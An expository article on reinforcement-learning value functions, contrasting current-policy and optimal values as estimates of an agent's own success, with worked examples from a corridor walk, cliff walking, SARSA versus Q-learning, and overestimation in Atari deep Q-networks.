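# Do value functions estimate an agent's own competence? Current-policy value, optimal value and self-evaluation

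## Current-policy value, optimal value and the chance of success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. Nearly all its methods estimate value functions, which assign each situation a number for the reward an agent can expect to collect from then on. Game-playing programs use these numbers to choose moves, and robots and language models use them to learn.

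The return an agent can expect depends on how it will act. The current-policy value assumes that the agent keeps acting as it does now, so it forecasts how well this agent will do. The optimal value assumes the best possible action at every later step, so it describes what the situation allows, and an agent can estimate it correctly and still play badly. Only the current-policy value could be an estimate of the agent's own competence. In practice, similar networks with similar training rules produce both values, and a reader can't tell from the number alone which one it is.

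### A walker in a corridor

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a walker on a row of five squares. The walker starts in the middle and moves one square left or right at each step. Stepping off the right end earns a reward of 1, stepping off the left end earns 0, and either ends the episode. In the textbook the moves are random, but here we assume the walker chooses them.

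The state is the square the walker is on, and the actions are left and right. A policy, written π, is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. One policy is to toss a fair coin on every square, and another is to always go right. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, which in the corridor is either 1 or 0.

Many set-ups discount later rewards. They fix a number γ between 0 and 1, the discount rate, and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay:

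G_t = R_{t+1} + γ R_{t+2} + γ² R_{t+3} + …

Here G_t is the return from time t, and R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at time t. A walker who always goes right leaves the corridor on the third step. The return is 1 with γ = 1 and 0.9² = 0.81 with γ = 0.9, although the walker is equally sure to leave in both cases.

### The four value functions

The current-policy value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent keeps acting by its present policy π. "Expected" means averaged over everything random, the agent's own coin tosses as well as the environment's. This value satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

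V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ V^π(s′) ]

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to next state s′ and reward r. The bracket contains the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the two sums average it over all actions and outcomes. For the coin-tossing walker with γ = 1, the equation makes each square's value the average of its two neighbours' values, counting the left exit as 0 and the right exit as 1. From left to right, the values are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

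The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ Σ_{a′} π(a′|s′) Q^π(s′, a′) ]

The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected return from s that any policy could achieve with the available actions. Its Bellman equation, and that of the matching action value Q*, put a maximum where the policy's average used to be:

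V*(s) = max_a Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ V*(s′) ]

Q*(s, a) = Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′) ]

V* does not depend on the agent's policy π, so it stays the same while the agent learns or gets worse, and changes only if the task changes. It is also harder to compute than V^π. Ahilan (2023) notes in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* that the equation for V^π is linear and can be solved directly, while the maximum in the equation for V* makes it non-linear, so solving it generally takes repeated approximation.

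In the corridor with γ = 1, Q^π and Q* differ widely for a step left from the middle square. Q^π is 1/3 if the walker tosses coins, while Q* is 1 because a perfect walker would turn round after the bad step and lose nothing.

Sutton and Barto's five-by-five gridworld, with γ = 0.9, illustrates the same point with recurring rewards. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. The best square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the bottom edge. For an agent that moves at random, this square is worth only 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because the square where the agent lands is worth −1.3 (10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) ≈ 8.8). An agent following the optimal policy returns directly for another 10, and under that policy the square is worth 24.4. Both values are correct, but a randomly moving agent that used 24.4 to estimate its own return would overestimate it by 15.6.

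### When value is a probability of success

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds, which ends the episode, and no other reward, and that there is no discounting. The return of a run is then 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it does not, so the expected return is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success). V^π(s) is therefore the probability that the agent succeeds from s if it keeps following its current policy. For the coin-tossing walker, the value of 5/6 on the last square means that, on average, five in six runs from there end on the right.

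In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) defines V^π for a 0-or-1 outcome as the probability that a run under π ends in success given the current state, and Q^π as the same probability given the current state and action. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and success could be a correct final answer. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) prove that a robot planner's value is likewise the probability of reaching a goal set before a failure set, provided that the first visit to either ends the attempt.

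Reading a value as the chance of success can easily be wrong, most often because of discounting. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that comes after a delay of ten steps contributes 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A value of 0.60 can therefore mean certain success after that delay, or a 60% chance of immediate success. Sutton and Barto offer a way to keep a probability interpretation by treating discounting as a chance of termination. The 0.60 is then the probability of succeeding before an interruption that has a 5% chance of occurring at every step. This is a valid probability, but few users are interested in it because the actual agent isn't being interrupted.

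Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, faced this problem when they wanted a robot to explain its choices to lay people. They argued that a Q-value of −0.181 would not help people understand why the robot turned left, whereas a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal would. They point out that in a task with one final reward, a discounted Q-value is roughly that reward times γⁿ, where n is the number of actions still to go, so it encodes the distance to the goal. They therefore add a second table beside the Q-values, which the robot updates without discounting and with a success flag, 1 or 0, in place of the reward. This table holds a current-policy value in the sense above, because it follows the moves the robot actually makes.

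Cruz and colleagues also tried a logarithmic formula that converts the discounted value directly into a chance of success. Its estimates stayed close to the counted frequency of success in their tasks, probably because a longer route there gave the robot more opportunities to go wrong. The formula can't work in general, because certain success after ten steps and an immediate 60% chance of success have the same discounted value. It therefore gives the same estimate for both (0.89, if the final reward is 1 and the robot's moves always work as intended).

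Rewards for partial progress, often called shaped rewards, also make value a poor measure of the chance of success. In another task from Cruz and colleagues, a robot arm sorts six objects. It earns 0.4 for each of the first five and 1 for completing the set. Misplacing an object earns −1 and ends the episode. An arm that always sorted four objects and then misplaced the fifth would have an undiscounted value of 0.6 (4 × 0.4 − 1) but no chance of success.

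Entropy bonuses also make value differ from the chance of success. Some algorithms encourage exploration by giving the agent a small reward for keeping its choices random, and they include the expected bonuses in the value. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and it is 0.69 nats for a fair coin toss between two actions. With a weight of 0.01, a hundred such choices add 0.69 to the value without making success more likely.

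### Skill and circumstance

Even where V^π is exactly a probability of success, it doesn't show how much a better policy could raise that probability. Suppose that in state A one button always leads to success and the other always leads to failure, and the agent presses the first 30% of the time. In state B the buttons do nothing, and a coin with a 30% chance of success decides the outcome. V^π is 0.3 in both states, but V* is 1.0 in A, where the best policy always succeeds, and 0.3 in B, where the choice of policy makes no difference.

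The difference V* − V^π is the shortfall, often called regret in the literature, which is the return lost because the agent does not act optimally. It is 0.7 in A and 0 in B, so a V^π of 0.3 may belong to a poor player in an easy position or to a faultless player in a hard one. The corridor has the same ambiguity. The textbook's walker, whom chance moves, and a walker who chooses by tossing a coin produce the same sequences of squares and rewards, so we could not distinguish them from a record of squares and rewards. But from the middle square, the coin-tossing walker gets on average only half the return it could, while the textbook's walker has nothing to improve.

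| Situation | V^π | V* | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A: the agent picks the right button 30% of the time | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| State B: a 30% coin decides | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Corridor, middle square, walker tosses a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Corridor, middle square, chance moves the walker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Russo's two-armed bandit | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

The last row is an example from Russo. An agent chooses between two levers with equal probability; one succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The agent fails in half its attempts, but always pulling the better lever would only lower its failure rate to 49.5%.

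Someone deciding whether to give this agent a task needs to know V^π but not the reasons behind it, while someone deciding whether more training would help needs to know how far V^π falls short of the optimal value. V^π alone does not measure competence if "competence" means skill rather than results.

Action values contain some of the information missing from V^π. In state A, Q^π is 1 for the right button and 0 for the wrong one; in state B it is 0.3 for both. Russo measures this spread with action-influence, the variance of Q^π over the agent's own choices divided by the square of its mean. It is 2.33 in state A, 0 in state B and 0.0001 for the two levers. Russo proves that action-influence at every state equals the relative gain from changing the current choice to imitate the actions taken in successful runs. In state A, the imitator always presses the right button, which raises the value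 from 0.3 to 1, a relative gain of 2.33.

But the measure is zero for an agent that never varies its actions, no matter how large the shortfall. It also does not detect later mistakes. If the agent will make mistakes later whichever button it presses now, both action values will be equally low, and the state will look like B.

Outside small tasks, people can rarely compute the shortfall. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its optimality equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. The value of a stronger policy gives only a lower bound on V*. Text generation is an exception. The model's choice of token fully determines the next state, so the environment adds no randomness. If a fixed rule decides what counts as correct, and some continuation of the text would satisfy it, then V* is 1, because some possible policy writes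 that continuation. V* then shows only that a correct answer is still reachable, and only V^π depends on how capable the model is.

### Where the numbers come from

Agents do not know V^π or V* and have to learn estimates from data. The policy being evaluated is the target policy, and the policy that produced the data is the behaviour policy, written μ. Learning is on-policy if the two are the same and off-policy if they differ. Park and colleagues, for instance, work with recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. A plain average of outcomes in these recordings gives the operators' success rate, regardless of how well the robot would do on its own. An agent's own records also become off-policy as training changes the agent.

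Importance sampling can correct for records produced by a different policy. Suppose the records come from the coin-tossing walker, and we want the value for a walker who goes right three times in four. The method multiplies each recorded return by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for every step right and by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for every step left, so that runs typical of the target policy count for more. From the middle square, the unweighted average tends to 1/2, the coin-tosser's value, while the weighted average tends to 27/28, the other walker's value. The method requires that μ at least sometimes takes every action the target policy would take, and over long runs the weights can become so extreme that the estimate is useless.

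The estimate also depends on the target it is trained towards. A Monte Carlo target is the return that actually followed a state. Each target is noisy because it depends on a long series of random events, but on-policy targets are correct on average. Averaging the returns from many continuations of one state under the agent's own policy therefore gives a Monte Carlo estimate of V^π, which is the natural reference for checking any other estimate. This takes a fair number of runs. If the true success rate is 0.3, a hundred continuations still leave a standard error of almost five percentage points.

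A bootstrapped target combines the outcome observed so far with a later value estimate for the rest. In Sutton and Barto's example, a driver leaving the motorway expects to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects to need another 10, and the drive from the exit ends up taking 23. The Monte Carlo target for the estimate at the exit is 23, available on arrival. The bootstrapped target is 10 + 10 = 20, available while the driver is still behind the truck. Bootstrapping lets an agent learn before the outcome is known and usually reduces noise, but it introduces bias because any error in the later estimate feeds into the earlier one. If learning converges, the estimates settle at a fixed point, the value function at which the learning rule stops changing them on average. For a table of values, on-policy data and a fixed policy, that fixed point is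 V^π itself, so bootstrapping alone does not stop the estimates from being forecasts of the agent's results.

Whether to estimate V^π or V* is a third choice, separate from the other two. The coin-tosser's records can be used for either. Averaging whole returns gives the coin-tosser's own value, and so does bootstrapping from the move the coin-tosser made next. Weighting the returns gives the value of the walker who favours the right, using off-policy data and no bootstrapping. Bootstrapping from the best next move gives V*, and this is what separates Q-learning from the related algorithm SARSA. An off-policy estimate is therefore not always an estimate of V*, and a bootstrapped estimate can be of either V^π or V*.

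The choices interact in one respect. When off-policy data and bootstrapping are combined with a function that generalises across states, such as a neural network, the estimates may grow without limit, and then they don't match any policy's return. Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad".

A label such as "value network" doesn't establish whether the output estimates the agent's own competence. That depends on whose future behaviour the estimate assumes and whether the agent then behaves that way.

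## Cliff walking: two value tables for one walker

Sutton and Barto use a small gridworld to show how much the assumed behaviour affects a value estimate. The walker can learn either the value of its current policy or the optimal value, using learning rules that differ in one term.

The grid is four squares high and twelve wide. The walker starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the goal in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move up, down, left or right earns −1, but a step into the cliff earns −100 and puts the walker back at the start. The episode ends only at the goal and there is no discounting, so without falls the return is minus the number of moves. The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge of the cliff. A route along the top row takes 17 moves but stays well clear of the cliff.

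The walker's policy is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest value in its table, and with probability ε it picks one of the four actions at random, which lets it discover better routes. The textbook sets ε to 0.1, so on every step the walker has a 2.5% chance of randomly moving down. If it does so on the row just above the cliff, it falls.

### The term that differs

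SARSA and Q-learning both keep a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action on each square. After every move they shift the entry for that move part of the way towards a bootstrapped target:

SARSA: Q(S_t, A_t) ← Q(S_t, A_t) + α [ R_{t+1} + γ Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) − Q(S_t, A_t) ]

Q-learning: Q(S_t, A_t) ← Q(S_t, A_t) + α [ R_{t+1} + γ max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) − Q(S_t, A_t) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves. SARSA uses the next square's entry for A_{t+1}, the action the walker takes there, even if that action is a random slip. (The name stands for the state, action, reward, state and action used in the update.) Q-learning uses the highest entry on the next square, whichever action the walker takes there.

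Suppose the table already holds the correct optimal values, and the walker steps right onto an edge square five moves from the goal. That square's entries are −5 for right, −7 for up, −7 for left and −113 for down, since a fall gives a reward of −100 and the walk from the start takes another 13 moves at −1 each. Q-learning's target for the step is always −1 + (−5) = −6, which equals the step's current entry, so the entry doesn't change. SARSA's target is −6 if the walker goes right next, but −114 if it moves down. Averaged over the walker's possible next actions, the target is −8.8, so SARSA lowers the entry. The same thing happens all along the edge, and the reductions accumulate towards the start until the longer route has the higher estimated value.

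The Q-learning table contains the penalty for a fall, but only in the entries for stepping down. The maximum never selects those entries, so the penalty never affects the values of earlier squares.

*When the Best Move Isn't Optimal* (John, 1994) introduced a variant now known as Expected SARSA. It replaces the value of the action taken next with the average over all the actions the policy might take, so in the example its target is −8.8 every time. Sutton and Barto point out that Expected SARSA becomes Q-learning if the average is taken under a policy that always chooses the best-looking action. The rules differ only in the policy they assume from the next square on.

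### What each walker learns and scores

In the textbook's experiment, Q-learning learns the values of the optimal policy and sends the walker along the edge, where it occasionally falls. SARSA learns the longer route through the upper part of the grid. Over 500 episodes, SARSA's score settles at roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning's at roughly −50.

A rough calculation accounts for the −50. The edge walker has eleven chances to fall on each attempt, counting the start square, where a random step right also ends in the cliff. It avoids falling with probability 0.975¹¹, or about 0.76, so it averages 0.32 falls per episode. The falls subtract 32 points and the walking about 16. The converged Q-learning table gives the start a value of −13, which is the correct optimal value but about 35 points too high as a forecast of this walker's score.

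More training doesn't remove the gap. Sutton and Barto also show averages over 100,000 episodes, long after Q-learning has converged, and Q-learning still scores worse than Expected SARSA at every step size. The error is separate from Q-learning's tendency to overestimate even the optimal value, and that tendency matters more for the Atari agents.

### A 0.78 chance of arriving

In a simpler version, a fall ends the attempt, arriving earns 1 and falling earns 0. The edge route takes ten steps, each with a 2.5% chance of a random move off the cliff, and other random moves do no harm. A walker that takes this route while exploring arrives with probability 0.975¹⁰, so its current-policy value is about 0.78. The optimal value is 1, because a walker that never moves at random always arrives.

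The walker can also take a detour, which is safe at any exploration rate. To give the walker some reason to prefer the edge, suppose the extra distance lowers the return by 0.04, so the detour is worth 0.96. At 10% exploration, the detour is clearly better. The edge becomes better only if the walker explores less than about 1.6% of the time.

If exploration is switched off and the walker stays on the edge, it always arrives. The value of 0.78 was correct for the walker's earlier behavior, but it now understates the walker's chances by 0.22. The optimal value is still 1, which is now a correct forecast.

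| Walker | V^π | V* |
|---|---|---|
| Edge, 10% exploration | 0.78 | 1 |
| Edge, no exploration | 1 | 1 |
| Detour, any exploration rate | 0.96 | 1 |

If learning continues, the current-policy estimate catches up. A Monte Carlo estimate that moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome would climb from 0.78 to 0.97 in 20 safe arrivals. SARSA would take longer because its targets are still too low. But people often turn off learning and exploration together when training ends, which leaves the table at 0.78.

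The two values agree in the second row because the walker now acts optimally, as they would for any optimal agent. So when a value estimate matches the results of a near-perfect agent, that is only weak evidence that the estimate tracks the agent's actual performance. Turning exploration back on would be a better test, because the walker's success rate would drop to 0.78 and only the current-policy value would drop with it.

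Q-learning can also correctly forecast what a suboptimal walker will earn. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, note that its update is identical to SARSA's if the agent always takes the action that looks best. Suppose both routes start with an estimate of 0, and a walker that never explores happens to try the detour first. The detour's estimate rises above 0, so the walker keeps taking it and never tries the edge. Its Q-learning estimate for the detour converges to 0.96, which is what this walker earns, while the optimal value is 1.

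### Is the noise part of the agent?

Whether 0.78 or 1 better describes the edge walker's competence depends partly on whether the random steps count as the walker's own behavior. The walker's program produces them, but the programmer chose the exploration rate, and nothing in the value table can change it.

If a learner has to keep exploring, its random actions can change which action is best, as the title of John's paper suggests. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and a discount rate of 0.9. In one state, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 to an agent that never explores. If the agent explores half the time, left is worth 58.8 and right 58.6, because going right leads to a state where a random action can lose a lot of reward. An agent that explores this much but chooses by the optimal values would go right, even though left is better for it.

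Singh and colleagues also prove what SARSA converges to when the values are in a table and the step sizes shrink suitably. If the exploration rate stays fixed, SARSA converges to the values of the best policy among those that explore at that rate. If exploration fades out, but slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action, SARSA converges to the optimal values. The agent can do this, for example, by exploring with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. SARSA's values describe the agent's own behaviour in both cases, and in the second that behaviour becomes optimal.

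Mathematically, the noise can sit on either side. Sutton and Barto describe a modified environment that replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one a fraction ε of the time. An agent that never explores does exactly as well there as an ε-greedy agent with the same preferences does in the original. Moving the noise into the environment leaves V^π as it was, but it lowers V*, because now even the best policy suffers the slips. For the simplified cliff at 10% exploration, the move has this effect:

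| Route | V^π | V*, noise in agent | Shortfall | V*, noise in environment | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.78 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Detour | 0.96 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |

V^π is the same under both descriptions, so a forecaster only needs to know whether the noise will still be present in the runs being forecast. Someone judging skill has to decide whether the noise belongs to the agent or to the grid. If the question is whether a better agent could get a higher return on the same grid, the noise belongs to the agent, because a programmer can remove it without changing the grid.

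How much the choice matters depends on how much damage one random step can do. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) measures this as the return lost by acting at random once and optimally afterwards. On the edge of the simplified cliff the loss is 0.25, because one random move in four is fatal, and on the detour it is zero. Over ten steps along the edge with a 10% exploration rate, the estimated total loss is 0.25 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.25. The true loss is slightly smaller, 0.22, because a walker can fall only once.

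A value learned under exploration can overestimate how well the same agent will do without it. Shani and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen when the policy is the best possible one at its exploration rate, because exploring less afterwards never reduces its return. Other policies have no such guarantee. For example, a walker whose preferred action is to push against a wall reaches the goal only through its random steps, and without them it would stay stuck at the wall. The guarantee also fails for robots and other systems with continuous actions, which usually explore by adding Gaussian noise to each action. Shani and colleagues show that in some such tasks even the policy that is best under the noise does worse when the noise shrinks.

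The exploration rate may also depend on what the agent does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test environments, including one in which an agent walks towards a gold coin and can drink whisky on the way. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the coin. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning still value the state after drinking as if the agent would walk straight to the coin. They learn the best policy "if it could be followed", but the agent is very unlikely to follow it after drinking. On-policy methods such as SARSA take the random moves into account, so they can learn to avoid the whisky.

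*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) changes the source of the noise in this task. After the agent drinks the whisky, there is a 90% probability that a random action replaces the one its policy chose. The agent's exploration setting doesn't change, so its own program is as steady as before, but an estimate that ignores the replaced actions will still be too optimistic about how soon the agent will reach the gold.

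## Atari agents: predicted returns against returns achieved

On the cliff, the converged Q-learning table overstated the walker's score because its values did not account for the walker's random steps. Agents that learn Atari games by Q-learning overstate their returns even when they stop exploring, because the estimates themselves are too high. Researchers measured this by comparing the values trained agents predicted with the rewards they collected in play.

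### How a deep Q-network learns

Atari games have too many possible screens to store a value for each one in a table. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). The network receives the last four screen images and outputs an estimated value for each joystick action. The agent plays ε-greedily on these estimates, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

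A replay buffer stores the agent's most recent million moves. At each training step, the algorithm draws 32 of them at random and adjusts the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to their targets. Drawing at random breaks up long runs of nearly identical screens, but it also means that many of the moves come from older versions of the agent.

The target is the one from Q-learning, the reward plus the discounted highest estimate on the next screen. If the learning network also supplied the targets, every adjustment would move them. The 2015 version of DQN therefore takes them from a second network, the target network. This is a copy of the first, which stays frozen for 10,000 steps until the algorithm copies the weights again. With θ⁻ for the weights of the frozen copy, the target is

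R_{t+1} + γ max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a; θ⁻)

DQN's training also clips every reward to between −1 and 1, and the 2015 version uses a discount factor of 0.99. The return therefore can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, however many points the game awards. DQN estimates this clipped, discounted return, so even a perfect estimate would not predict the game score.

### Why the maximum inflates the estimates

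Suppose four actions are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent error drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the target uses the highest of the four, which usually has a positive error.

To find the average size of this effect for m actions, rescale each error e to u = (1 + e)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. The largest u is below x only if all m of them are, which has probability x^m. It follows that

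E[max u] = m/(m + 1), and E[max e] = 2m/(m + 1) − 1 = (m − 1)/(m + 1)

The maximum is too high by 0.6 on average for four actions, and by 0.89 for the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick. This effect, known as maximisation bias, is largest when all actions are equally good. It disappears if one action is better than the rest by more than 2, because the errors then can't change which estimate is highest.

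Uniform errors are a special case, but van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove a lower bound for errors of any kind. They again assume that all m actions are equally good, with true value V*(s). The errors must add up to zero, and their mean square is some C greater than zero. Then

max_a Q(s, a) ≥ V*(s) + √(C/(m − 1))

With four actions and C = 1/3, the mean square of the uniform errors above, the maximum is at least 1/3 too high. Errors of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and −1 reach this bound. The theorem applies whatever the source of the errors and doesn't require them to be independent.

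Random rewards are one source of error in value estimates. When the values are stored in a table, more data removes these errors, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) analyses Q-learning on a small task with k noisy actions and proves that after n episodes the expected overestimate is at least of the order σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Running a hundred times as many episodes makes this bound only ten times smaller.

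Neural networks also make errors without any noise, because they must estimate values for states missing from their training data. Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this with polynomials in place of a network. They gave all ten actions the same true value in any given state, then fitted a curve for each action to the exact values at a few states. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value in almost every state. A more flexible polynomial passed through all the sample points but had larger errors between them, and the overestimates grew.

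Bootstrapping then passes the inflated maximum on to earlier states. In a long game that never gives any reward, every true value is 0. If each state has four actions whose estimates have fresh errors between −1 and 1, the highest estimate at the last decision averages 0.6. One step earlier, the estimates train towards 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, and their own errors raise the average maximum to 1.194. Far enough back, it approaches 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. Real training corrects some of these errors, so the calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how small errors at each step can add up to a large one at the start.

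### Comparing predictions with returns

The agent's average score jumped around between evaluations, so Mnih and colleagues also monitored training by tracking the highest predicted value for each screen in a fixed set, averaged over the set. This average rose smoothly in all seven of their games. They took this as a sign of stable learning, but it doesn't establish that the predictions match the returns the agent achieves.

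Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN on 49 games, for about a week each, and regularly averaged the highest predicted value at each screen the agent visited during evaluation. After training, they ran the best policy found and computed the discounted return that followed each visited screen. Without bias, the average prediction at the end of training would match the average return. DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions grew so large that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale, and the scores dropped when the overestimation began. A researcher monitoring only the predictions would have seen them rise while the agent got worse. The test probably understates the gap in such games, because the returns come from the best policy rather than the final one.

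Their remedy, Double DQN, changes only the target. The learning network, with weights θ, selects the best-looking next action, and the target network supplies its value:

R_{t+1} + γ Q(S_{t+1}, argmax_a Q(S_{t+1}, a; θ); θ⁻)

If the two networks made independent errors, the second would be as likely to underestimate the selected action's value as to overestimate it, and the 0.6 in the example would disappear. In the games that van Hasselt and colleagues plotted, Double DQN's predictions were much closer to its returns. The median score over the 49 games also rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a human tester's score.

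But the target network is an older copy of the learning network and shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured how much overestimation remains. They trained Double DQN on 57 games with five random seeds per game. During evaluation, the agent made a random move once in a thousand steps. They averaged the predicted values over all the moves in completed episodes and subtracted the average clipped, discounted return that followed those moves. Double DQN still overestimated its returns in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored no points.

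The paper's own algorithm, Deep Double Q-learning, trains two sets of value estimates that share most of a network but learn from different samples of stored moves. Each set's training target uses that set to choose the next action and the other set to estimate the action's value. Compared with Double DQN, the algorithm overestimated less in 42 of the 57 games and had a higher average score over the whole of training in 47.

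Nagarajan and colleagues also tried variants that share fewer layers or use two fully separate networks, and these often underestimated the returns achieved. One likely reason is that the two sets of estimates have independent errors, so one set can select a poor action that the other values correctly. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the first set selects the worse one 20% of the time. The second set's value for the selected action then averages 0.8, which is what an agent acting on the first set alone would earn. The actual agent acts on the average of both sets, so it probably makes fewer mistakes and earns more than 0.8.

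Predictions can be inaccurate even if the average overestimate is zero. This would happen if an agent predicted 10 on every screen and its returns were 0 on half of them and 20 on the others. The average shows whether an agent's predictions are too high overall, but not whether they distinguish good positions from bad ones.

### Which return should the estimate match?

Mnih et al. derive the DQN target from the Bellman equation for Q*. But when they use the predicted values to measure progress, they describe them as an estimate of the reward the agent can obtain "by following its policy". Van Hasselt et al. and Nagarajan et al. likewise judge the estimates against the agent's own returns.

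An estimate of this kind could refer to three different quantities:

- Q*, the return under the best possible play.
- The value of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate.
- The value of the exploring policy, which also makes random moves and which the agent follows during training.

The first two are easy to confuse because Q-learning's target is also SARSA's target for an agent that always acts greedily, and the two values coincide once the estimates reach Q*. Before then, the greedy policy usually earns less than the optimum, and the measured overestimate has two parts:

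Q − Q^greedy = (Q − Q*) + (Q* − Q^greedy)

The first bracket is the error in estimating the return the game allows, and the second is how far the agent's play falls short of that return. Nobody can compute Q* for a full Atari game, so the Atari tests measure only the sum of the two. Part of the reported overestimation may therefore reflect a correct estimate of what the game allows, combined with imperfect play.

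An agent's return can fall far short of the optimal return. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) uses very short versions of Atari games, for which the optimal return is known. In a 70-step version of Atlantis, the optimal return is 7,933 points, but the most that DQN achieved was 3,222. A prediction of 7,933 at the start would have matched the optimal return but exceeded DQN's best return by 4,711 points. In a ten-step version of Assault, DQN reached the optimum of 105, so a prediction of 105 would have matched both the optimal return and DQN's own.

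Exploration can separate the greedy and exploring policies just as widely. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Atari games and then replayed their best ones with different rates of random moves:

| Random moves | Asterix score | Asteroids score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102,890 | 15,091 |
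| 0.1% | 98,264 | 11,105 |
| 1% | 66,113 | 3,536 |
| 5% | 7,152 | 1,521 |

The network is the same in every row, so a forecast that was accurate for the first row would be badly wrong for the last. Van Hasselt and colleagues used the 5% rate when they scored DQN and Double DQN. Discounted returns probably differ less than these scores. A discount factor of 0.99 puts almost two thirds of the weight on the next hundred moves, so a random move has less time to lower the return.

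Elfwing and colleagues trained these agents with Sarsa(λ), an extension of SARSA that also passes each correction back to earlier moves. Like SARSA, it estimates the value of the exploring policy and doesn't inflate the estimates by taking a maximum over actions. The predictions averaged 0.59 above the discounted returns in one full episode of Asterix and 0.23 below them in one of Asteroids. These are single episodes by the best agents, so they are only weak evidence. There is stronger evidence from a related on-policy agent for a simplified Tetris, tested over 1,000 games. Its predictions were about 0.4 too low for a game of average length, on a scale where the return cannot exceed 100.

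During learning, the estimates need not match any of the three quantities, or even the value of any policy. Suppose an agent has only one possible action, which earns 1 at every step, and γ is 0.9. The only policy has a value of 10. If the estimate starts at 0 and each update replaces it with its target, it becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, none of which is the value of a policy. This can happen even when the starting values are those of a policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a two-state engine-replacement problem, starting from the correct values for always replacing the engine. The first thirteen updates all produce values that no policy has. Chan, De Asis and Sutton (2020), in *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making*, observed such values in Q-learning, also on a two-state problem.

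With a neural network, the greedy policy also keeps changing. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that in a typical DQN run on Atari, a single update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. Even late in training on Pong, when the score had stopped improving, each update changed the action in about 5% of states. The stable score suggests that many of these changes hardly affect the return, so the greedy policy's value may be much steadier than the policy. Still, no single greedy policy lasts long enough for the network to learn its value.

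More training may not fix this, because a network can't represent every combination of choices. *ConQUR* (2020) gives an example in which the best policy the approximator can express is worth 0.5, but Q-learning settles on one worth 0.3. Q-learning's targets assume the agent will take a good action at a later state, even though no setting of the weights ranks that action highest there while also preserving the earlier choice that leads to that state.

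### Biased estimates and good play

An agent chooses by comparing estimates, so an error that is the same for every action doesn't change its choice. If two actions are worth 5 and 4, estimates of 25 and 24 still lead to the right choice, while estimates of 4.4 and 4.6 lead to the wrong one even though their average error is zero. In van Hasselt and colleagues' tests, DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its return. Overestimation is harmful when it is uneven, because bootstrapping then spreads false information about which states are better.

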